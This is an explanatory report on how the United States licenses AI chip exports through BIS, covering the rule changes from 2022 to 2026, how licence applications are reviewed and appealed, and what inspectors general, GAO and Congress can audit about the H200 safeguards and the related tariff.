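# How the United States licenses AI chip exports, and how inspectors general check the safeguards

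## Who controls AI chip exports, and who checks the controllers

The United States restricts foreign sales of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Sellers need an export licence to ship the most capable of them to China and many other destinations. A licence is the government's permission for a specific export to a specific recipient, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides licence applications and pursues violations. The Trump administration requested $303 million to run BIS in 2026, according to the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

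The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) and congressional committees review how BIS does this work, but they don't decide licence applications. They can try to find out whether BIS attached conditions to a sale, whether it later checked that the buyer was following them, and what it did when a buyer broke them.

### Why Washington restricts the chips

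The same chip can serve an online shop or a weapons laboratory. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explained why it restricts such chips. Advanced chips make it possible to build very large supercomputers and to train advanced AI models. Both can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. According to BIS, China's government wants these capabilities in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies, and limiting its supply of chips should slow its progress.

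Officials have invoked national security to justify selling chips as well as withholding them. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. Supporters of the chip sellers argue that sales abroad pay for some of that lead. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar argument when the bureau loosened its policy on sales to China in January 2026. He said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

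Either policy depends on the chips staying with the buyer whom BIS approved. Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a user, use or country that BIS did not authorise. It may be common, but its scale is very uncertain. CBS News reported in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that Epoch, a non-profit that studies AI, estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

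### What BIS does, and on what authority

ECRA gives BIS power over three kinds of movement: exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip stays under American control after the first sale, at least in law. The statute also authorises a list of controlled items, a licence requirement for them and a ban on moving them without permission. BIS implements these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which fill parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

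The EAR control AI chips mainly by performance and destination. BIS sets thresholds for a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and for other properties such as memory bandwidth. Whether a chip above a threshold needs a licence depends on where it is going and, in many cases, on where the recipient or its parent company is headquartered. BIS then applies a review policy to each licence application. A presumption of denial means BIS refuses unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review means it weighs the facts with no starting presumption.

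BIS can change these rules quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS cited this exemption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Some companies objected to this practice after the first chip rule in 2022. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

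The statute's reach is less settled for cloud computing, where a customer rents a chip's computing power without taking possession of the chip. BIS used to advise that the EAR did not cover such services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute. The bill has not become law, but BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Lawyers at WilmerHale say in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it is unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule.

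BIS also enforces the rules. It can bring administrative cases itself or refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, as CBS News explained in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. For example, according to the government's account, which MeriTalk summarised, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting chips. Commerce then sought sales records from the chipmaker Nvidia in May 2025 and visited the site with Singaporean authorities in June. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side.

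BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that it considers a risk. The list imposes a licence requirement, and BIS usually makes the licence hard to get. A letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July overstates this a little by describing listed companies as banned from doing business with the United States. The letter is right that the list needs constant updating, since a company can set up a new shell company under another name.

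### The chip rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS imposed new controls on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS simplified the chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to further groups of countries.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which made licensing worldwide and added a control on the weights (the learned parameters) of certain advanced AI models.
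- May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- January 2026: BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions.
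- July 2026: BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, covered five more countries and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

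The 2022 and 2023 controls on trade with China stayed in force after the Diffusion Rule ended, as Mondaq noted in *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The UAE remained in the licensing system after July because the exceptions apply only to recipients whom BIS has approved by name. The National Law Review corrected much of the reporting on this point.

Anyone who reviews a licence has to apply the rule in force on the day of the decision. An application to sell H200s to a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial in early January 2026 but could qualify for case-by-case review by the end of the month.

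### Who checks BIS

Outsiders cannot look up how BIS handled a sale, because ECRA requires the agency to keep certain licensing information confidential unless it determines that release is in the national interest. There are limited exceptions for requests from the responsible committees of Congress. Much of what the public knows about how BIS handles licences therefore comes from one of the three reviewing bodies or from insiders who talked to reporters.

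The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is part of the department but works independently of the officials it examines. Its auditors tend to pick questions with checkable answers. The OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had made its post-shipment verifications (visits to confirm that delivered goods are where they should be) in China and Hong Kong within the required time, and whether it had taken the required steps against potential violators. The OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) examined what BIS did to detect breaches of the controls on Russia and Belarus.

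GAO reviews programmes across the whole government on behalf of Congress. In December 2024 it reported on the chip rules after an 11-month audit. Much of the audit concerned the burden on companies, which told GAO that the rules were broad, unclear and costly to follow; GAO found that BIS had taken steps to help, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Details Progress, Challenges in Semiconductor Export Controls*. GAO planned two more reports, on subjects including enforcement. Like the OIG, it can make recommendations but cannot order BIS to adopt them, though BIS reports their status to Congress in its budget request.

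Congressional committees have the most ways to oversee export controls. They can hold hearings, write laws and set aside money for specific purposes. The 2026 spending package that both chambers passed set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the restrictions on advanced chips, Mondaq (2026) reported. Committees can also publish information that BIS may not. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under ECRA to release records of licences for nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which Korea JoongAng Daily described in *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Individual members mostly write letters. That month Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain of delay over Megaspeed, MeriTalk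 reported. Unlike an inspector general, members of Congress can also criticize the policy itself.

### Exporter compliance and agency compliance

When the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy advanced Nvidia chips, it set security and reporting requirements for them and announced that BIS would monitor whether they met them. A recipient's failure to file its reports would be a failure of exporter compliance, a term that covers both the seller and the recipient. It would be a failure of agency compliance if the recipient filed everything but nobody at BIS read it.

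BIS can follow every procedure and still fail to keep chips from a barred user. In an invented example, an American supplier applies to sell 2,000 chips to a cloud company in a third country. BIS screens the buyer and its owners and issues a licence that forbids resale. Six months after delivery, it sends an officer, who counts 2,000 chips in the racks. Three months later, the buyer ships the chips to a laboratory that is barred from receiving them.

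Now suppose BIS was supposed to make the same visit and never did, but the buyer was honest and the 2,000 chips never left the building. An inspector general who read both files would fault BIS only for the missed visit, even though it caused no harm.

Chips can be smuggled even when BIS follows its rules, so a report of smuggling does not by itself show that BIS broke one. In an earlier audit, the OIG reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years and found none approved contrary to the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. That finding covers only the approval decisions in the sample, not where the goods ended up.

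Agency compliance still matters for diversion, though the connection is visible only across many licences. Missing one visit to an honest buyer does no harm, but an agency that routinely misses visits cannot tell which buyers are honest.

### What an inspector general can answer

An inspector general can find out whether BIS set a safeguard, followed it and enforced it. For example, the H200 rule of January 2026 requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the customer will screen its own users. Auditors could check the files to see whether each application included this certification, whether BIS tested the claim, and what BIS did about any claims that proved false.

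Auditors need a written standard to measure against, and some standards lack detail. In the January rule, BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. Auditors can establish whether BIS confirmed anything at all, but they would have a much harder time showing that it did too little.

Whether the United States should sell H200s to China is a policy question, and auditors have no standard for judging it. President Trump announced the decision to allow the sales on 8 December 2025, and BIS wrote the rule that carried it out. BIS does not always write its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An inspector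 general may think either decision is foolish but cannot overrule it.

In practice, people ask both sorts of question at once. In a letter requesting a review of the chip licences for the UAE, House Oversight Democrats asked whether BIS and Commerce officials had followed appropriate safeguards and whether BIS had assessed the impact on national security before the sales. Reviewers can answer those questions from the licence files. The Democrats also asked whether the decision to start approving licences came from the White House or from Commerce, and whether outside financial interests had influenced it. The first is a question of fact and the second of possible misconduct, so neither is off limits merely because the decision was one of policy. But answering them would take testimony and records from well beyond the licence files.

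The Diffusion Rule is a harder case. It formally remained in the regulations from May 2025 until November 2026, while BIS's enforcement staff had instructions to ignore it. An inspector general could record that BIS did not enforce a published rule, but most people would call the choice to abandon it a policy decision, and BIS had announced that decision openly.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review" before granting the licences that Mast made public, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Someone who favours the sales could still want to know whether it had. Case-by-case review means weighing each application on its facts, and the licence files should show whether anyone did so.

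## How a licence application is decided

Suppose that in March 2026 an American exporter wants to sell 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. Its licence application would go through the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* of the EAR. *Part 750* closely follows *Administration of Export Controls* (Executive Order 12981), in which President Clinton (1995) divided licensing decisions among several departments.

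Clinton wrote the order for an older export statute but extended it to any successor, which is now ECRA. At least one later order, Executive Order 13026 of 1996 (reproduced by the online archive IPMall), amended it to give the Justice Department a vote on encryption products, but this change doesn't affect chips. The time limits below are in calendar days and come from part 750 as it stood on 1 March 2026.

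### Classification and filing

The exporter starts with the chip's export control classification number, the code for its entry on the government's control list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them generally fall under 3A090 and 4A090. An exporter that isn't sure of the number can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. BIS's answer is likely to be the earliest record a reviewer will find.

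BIS considers a chip's specifications as well as its classification number when deciding how to treat an application. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), a chip bound for China gets case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A faster chip can face a presumption of denial even if it has the same classification number. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications on the application before any chips leave the country.

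The exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system. The application names the buyer and the other parties and describes the goods and their intended use. For H200s, the exporter also supplies certifications about matters such as American supply and the buyer's security. The rule is unclear about when these are due. One passage requires them in the application, while another lets the exporter qualify for case-by-case review by promising to send them before export. BIS could apparently approve the sale before receiving the certifications, so a reviewer should check when they arrived.

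BIS then registers the application by entering it in its processing system, which starts the 90-day limit for a decision. Part 750 requires BIS to register complete applications "promptly" but sets no deadline. If BIS can't get a serious defect corrected, it returns the application with a notice of what is wrong. A resubmission counts as a new application with a new 90-day limit, so a company might wait five months for its licence while BIS's records show a decision within 90 days.

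### Review by BIS and other departments

A licensing officer has nine days from an application's registration to complete a first review. The officer checks the item's classification and the documents, and BIS considers each party's reliability and any intelligence BIS has about them. By the ninth day BIS should have asked for missing information, returned the application because the item needs no licence, approved it, announced that it intends to refuse it, or referred it to other departments.

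Part 750 encourages BIS to decide applications alone where it can, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application unless they have waived review for that type. The H200 application would presumably go to them, since BIS controls these chips for regional stability, which part 750 lists as a concern of both Defense and State. Energy mainly looks at nuclear proliferation.

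When BIS refers an application, it must send it to all the reviewing departments at the same time, with its recommendations and analysis. These are probably the most useful documents in the file for a later reviewer, because they show BIS's view of the sale before the other departments replied.

If the officer doubts that the Shanghai company is what it claims to be, BIS can arrange a pre-licence check, in which officials try to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. If the Chinese government prevents the check, BIS has to take that into account. BIS made only 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, compared with 1,786 verifications after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. It processed about 30,500 applications that year, or about 560 for every pre-licence check, so a reviewer shouldn't read much into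 a file without one.

A pre-licence check can also stop the 90-day clock, provided BIS requests it within five days of deciding it is necessary and analyses the result within five days. The clock stops too while the exporter answers questions, or while BIS waits for another government to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. An application can therefore take longer than 90 days without a breach of the rules, and a reviewer needs the date of every request and reply to tell whether BIS was late.

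The other departments have 10 days to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. One that recommends approval doesn't have to give reasons. If a department sends nothing within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

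Suppose a company applies to send 5,000 chips to China. State recommends approval in one line, Energy never replies, and Defense recommends denial because it fears the buyer will rent computing time to a military laboratory. Only Defense has to give its reasons in writing. If Defense had also recommended approval, the file could have met the requirements of part 750 without any of the three departments giving a reason for allowing the export. The file would still contain BIS's own analysis, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether Energy had studied the application.

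### When departments disagree

Defense's objection sends the application to the Operating Committee, a group of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Secretary appoints its chair. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend, formally without a vote, but the committee does not decide by voting. The chair considers the recommendations and decides. The exporter can present information in person at an open session.

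If the chair approves the sale, Defense can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of roughly assistant secretary rank decide by majority. The next level of appeal is the Export Administration Review Board, which is made up of the department heads and chaired by the Commerce Secretary. It also decides by majority, and a department that loses there can appeal to the President.

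Commerce thus controls the first decision in a dispute, but the other departments can outvote it on appeal. A department has five days to appeal. The first appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, and later ones must come from the head of the department. A Pentagon analyst who thinks the Shanghai sale is a mistake therefore has to persuade busy senior officials that an appeal is worth their time.

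| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | BIS | 9 | Requests for information; referral with BIS's analysis |
| Outside review | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | Recommendations, with reasons if for denial |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | Chair's decision |
| First appeal | Senate-confirmed official | 5 | Written appeal citing the legal basis |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of members | 11 | Notice of the decision |
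| Second appeal | Head of the dissenting department | 5 | Letter citing the legal basis |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of members | 11 | Notice of the decision |
| Appeal to the President | Head of the dissenting department | 5 | Letter to the President |

These limits add up to exactly 90 days, so the departments should finish on time even with an application that goes to the President, who has no deadline. The written appeals are especially useful to a reviewer because they show who objected and on what legal ground. A missing appeal can also show that a department gave up, for example if Defense opposed the sale in April but never appealed.

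### Approval, refusal and appeal

BIS can approve the application in full or in part, refuse it, or return it without a decision. For example, BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba sought and all of the chips Tencent sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

If an application is approved, the exporter receives a numbered licence that limits quantity and value and usually lasts four years. The licence covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, and conditions can narrow it further. These conditions can bind the exporter, the buyer or both. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. The exporter must also keep the licence, the supporting documents and the shipping records, so its files will contain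 some of the evidence that the buyer knew the terms.

The public rarely sees the licence conditions. Nvidia said only that its licences for China came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and if the exporter lied to obtain it, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. A licence's conditions stop binding the exporter and the buyer if BIS later changes the rules so that the same export would need no licence or would qualify for an exception, but breaches from before the change still count as violations. A reviewer who finds that a buyer stopped filing reports should therefore check whether the licence still required them.

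If BIS decides to deny an application, it has five days to send the exporter a letter stating that it intends to do so. The letter must give the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, the specific considerations behind the decision. It must also describe any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces a different decision within 45 days of the letter, the denial becomes final, and the exporter has another 45 days to appeal within the department. Clinton stated that his order created no right to judicial review.

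Refusals are therefore much better documented than approvals. An exporter can demand reasons for a refusal and contest them, but it has no cause to contest an approval. Only another department can formally challenge an approval under this procedure, and it loses the chance to object if it doesn't respond within 30 days.

### Who made the decisions in 2025 and 2026

More than 20 people familiar with BIS, all speaking anonymously, described a rather different process to Bloomberg, whose report TTNews published as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Several said Under Secretary Kessler had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, many of them routine, and earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual ones. Kessler now had an IT system that sped up his checks and let him block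 any licence. Under the rules, the under secretary settles appeals but has no other defined role in licensing.

Several people also said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick often demanded the final word and had delayed matters ranging from chip licences to staff travel. When chip companies complained of delays, Kessler told them to simply call him to get a licence approved, according to people familiar with the matter.

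Commerce's spokespeople declined to comment. An unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. The person acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended the closer control as a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping decisions with serious consequences for national security had ended.

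These accounts are hard to judge from outside. Twenty sources are a lot for a story about licensing procedure, but only some of them addressed each claim. The person who defended the bureau, also anonymous, described many of those who had left as disgruntled. The two sides agree that political appointees took more control than before, but disagree about Lutnick's part in it and whether it slowed licensing.

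Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, wrote the letter to BIS that the committee published in July 2026. She asked Kessler whether he was personally reviewing applications and in what circumstances. She also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were still meeting regularly. If they weren't, that could be more serious than delays, because those committees are where other departments can challenge Commerce. She asked for answers by 12 August.

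### Delays and lost staff

Licensing slowed down. Warren put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and noted that BIS had processed 20% fewer applications than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023. TTNews reported that licences for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its member companies. The bureau's anonymous defender pointed out that chips going to allies need a licence only in special cases, for example if they could be used in missiles, so the association's figure may reflect unusually difficult applications.

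An average of 62 days is well within the 90-day limit set by Clinton's order and the EAR (Warren's letter calls the limit statutory). But the average presumably covers only applications that BIS finished, so an application that BIS never decides doesn't affect it. Warren cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. If those reports are right, BIS was exceeding the limit in those cases unless something had paused the 90-day count.

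Bloomberg's sources blamed the slowdown on central review, departures and unclear policy. They also said that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing soon after the administration took office. That pause lasted months, according to one person and to photographs of an officer's written procedures. Kessler reportedly told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause, and people familiar with the meeting said the remark drew groans. The bureau's defender disputed this account of the meeting.

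The same person blamed the drop in processed licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and partly on a 15% fall in applications between 2024 and 2025. The fall in applications could explain much of the drop, which Bloomberg's sources put at about 25% in 2025. The shutdown is a weaker explanation because it began on 1 October 2025, so it can't account for the long waits that chip companies reported in the first half of that year.

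BIS was also short of experienced people. Its headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to federal personnel data that Bloomberg cited. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, the unit that handles applications, had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Congress gave BIS a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement posts. The bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July.

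Exporters argue that such delays lose them sales to foreign competitors. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of the companies facing long waits said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already fill the order. The companies have an interest in saying so, but a long delay can lose them the sale just as a refusal would, without the letter of reasons that a refusal requires.

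### Central control and the written record

Even if the reports about them are accurate, Kessler and Lutnick didn't break the licensing rules by making decisions themselves. Clinton's order preserved the Commerce Secretary's power to make final decisions on licences and to delegate that power. It also lets the Secretary call a meeting to consider a particular application. Part 750 assigns most decisions to BIS, which Kessler runs, and doesn't specify who in BIS must make them.

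There is also a reasonable case for senior control. A licensing officer can judge whether the Shanghai company is genuine, but a senior official is better placed to decide how the sale fits with a trade negotiation or a new presidential policy. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler for preferring strict conditions on individual licences to the country-wide caps the Biden administration had planned.

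The law limits how officials use their control. They can't ignore the 90-day deadline or stop another department from appealing, and they must send the exporter reasons when they refuse. They can avoid that last duty if nobody calls a veto a refusal. Suppose every department supports the Shanghai sale but Kessler blocks it in the IT system. The exporter should get a letter within five days if BIS treats this as a decision. If BIS treats the application as pending, the exporter gets nothing, and a later reviewer can see only that the application stalled.

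Approvals are harder still to review. Suppose BIS's referral recommended 2,000 chips, no department objected, and the final licence was for 5,000. The buyer may have supplied better evidence of its security, or a senior official may have wanted to help the exporter. If the file doesn't explain the change, an auditor can report that the explanation is missing, but would need emails and interviews to learn the reason. Commerce has said that its H200 licences follow the January rule and its case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, but a file like this one couldn't confirm that.

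Central control could make auditing easier if Kessler's IT system logs who blocked or released each application, when, and why. It is not publicly known whether the system records reasons. Phone calls are a bigger problem. Companies say Kessler invited them to call him, and if a call changes the outcome of an application, an auditor will learn of it from the file only if someone wrote it down.

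## The safeguards attached to AI chip exports

Outsiders rarely see the conditions on individual licences, so they have to judge the safeguards mainly from the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China and the November 2026 rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

### Which chips qualify for sale to China

Under the January rule in the Federal Register, only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau can get case-by-case review. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from a third country and for sales to Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States before it can send them to China.

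The chip's TPP must also be below 21,000. TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. According to Nvidia's specifications, the most powerful version of the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but TPP excludes this speedup. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

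### What the exporter has to certify

The rule makes the exporter responsible for every certification, even when someone else has the relevant information. It lets BIS choose how to check the certifications, so the third column below lists who could check each one.

| Requirement | Who vouches for it | Who could verify it | Proof on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Exporter, then a laboratory | BIS, by comparing the two | Specifications; laboratory certificate |
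| No delay to American orders | Exporter | BIS, from order records; American customers | Supply data |
| No diversion of foundry capacity | Exporter | The foundry; BIS, from production contracts | Supporting data |
| Exports to China at most half of American shipments | Exporter | BIS, from sales and export records | Shipment totals |
| No military or other barred users | Exporter | BIS and other departments, using intelligence | Exporter's confirmation |
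| Screening of remote users | Customer, through the exporter | BIS, from the customer's records | Description of procedures; list of users |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Customer, through the exporter | BIS, from the customer's records | Exporter's verification |
| Physical security | Exporter, describing the customer's site | Officials who visit | Written description |

The exporter must promise not to fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American customer's order for any of its advanced chips. The promise also covers American companies waiting for Nvidia chips newer than the H200. BIS could test it by comparing order dates with delivery dates, and a customer whose chips arrived late would have good reason to complain.

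The promise about foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, is much harder to check. The exporter certifies that production for China won't use capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. To test that, BIS would need to know what the foundry would have made instead, and for whom. The exporter must supply supporting data, but the foundry doesn't have to sign anything.

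The limit on China's share is easier to audit. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to users in the United States by the time it applies, exports of that chip to China and Macau can't exceed 500,000. The rule counts total processing performance (TPP) rather than chips, but for a single model the limit is the same. A chip that Nvidia made only for China couldn't qualify, since its American shipments would be zero.

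The rule doesn't make clear whether chips that BIS has licensed but exporters haven't yet shipped count towards the limit, so BIS could license too many. Suppose two exporters each apply to send 300,000 H200s to China before either has shipped any. Each application is within the limit, but together they exceed it by 100,000. A reviewer should check whether BIS kept a running total and what it included.

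### The customer's security and its remote users

BIS's summary of the rule describes a customer that has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures" and will screen its users rigorously. The binding text requires less. The exporter must get a description of the customer's screening procedures, pass it to BIS, and describe the physical security of the site. BIS can refuse a licence if it finds the procedures weak, but the text sets no minimum standard for the screening or the security, so an auditor would struggle to show that BIS should have refused one.

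A Chinese cloud company could rent its H200s over the internet to a weapons laboratory without moving the chips. The exporter therefore has to confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The list would presumably include most customers of a cloud company in Shanghai.

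If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify, through the customer if necessary, what will happen to the AI models that the customer's users train. The customer may not transfer a model's weights to anyone not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

BIS gets all of this information from the exporter, which mostly has to rely on the customer. The list of users also goes out of date as soon as the cloud company signs a new client. The rule doesn't require the exporter to update the list, but BIS can add that requirement to the licence.

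### Independent testing

The laboratory test is the only part of the January rule that requires an independent party to examine the chips before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't be under the control of a company from China or another listed country, hold a stake in any party to the sale, or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. For each shipment, it chooses a sample and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before export.

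BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another. The risk of disqualification gives laboratories a reason to be careful, although exporters still choose and pay them. Testing can confirm that a shipment contains H200s rather than faster chips, but not who will use them.

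The EAR generally require exporters to keep their records for five years, which should be long enough for an audit. It is less certain how much evidence those records contain. BIS expected the rule to produce about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take applicants 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to document a foundry's alternative production plans, though official estimates of this kind are often a formality.

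### The 25% tariff

When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. His administration collects the money through a tariff that he imposed by proclamation on 14 January 2026. It took effect the next day, along with the BIS rule. According to Mondaq, the tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands, 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, each with its own range of memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second.

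The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. Most of the chips it taxes are therefore bound for other countries.

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, described the process in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the chips undergo their review. They then go to China under a BIS licence. The government would collect $25 million on a shipment worth $100 million.

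The legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the President to restrict imports that threaten national security after the Commerce Department has investigated them. Wyden and Neal asked the department to preserve its records of the investigation, including a report it allegedly sent to Trump on 22 December 2025, two weeks after he announced the sales.

According to a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Representative Amo (2026), the 25% share was probably illegal because ECRA prohibits fees in connection with the approval of licences. The letter is dated 12 January, two days before the proclamation, so its objection was to Trump's announcement rather than the tariff itself.

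The government could point out that an importer owes the tariff because the chips enter the country, not because BIS approves an application, and that the tariff can also apply to chips bound for countries other than China. Critics can reply that the H200s enter the country only because BIS requires this before it will consider their sale to China case by case. The critics seem to have the better explanation of why the tariff exists, since Trump announced the sales and the payment together, and the rule and the tariff took effect on the same day. A court might still treat the rule and the tariff as legally separate.

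Wyden and Neal object that the arrangement appears to be an unconstitutional export tax. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and they regard the tariff as such a tax under another name. They also argue that Trump has reversed the purpose of section 232. Congress meant it for imports that endanger the country, but the security concern with these H200s is where they go after they leave the United States.

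Even a lawful tariff could affect licensing decisions. Amo warned in a letter that the revenue would encourage the government to approve more chips than national security justifies. A licensing officer doesn't personally gain from the money, since customs duties ordinarily go to the Treasury. The incentive is more plausible for senior officials who want to show that the policy raises money, and insiders say those officials now control many licensing decisions. A reviewer would need a document or a witness to show that revenue was the reason for an approval, since the fact that an approval brought in revenue isn't evidence of motive.

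### The limit on rented computing power

The January rule did little about Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that requirement left unclear whether it covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time. Many companies assumed it didn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

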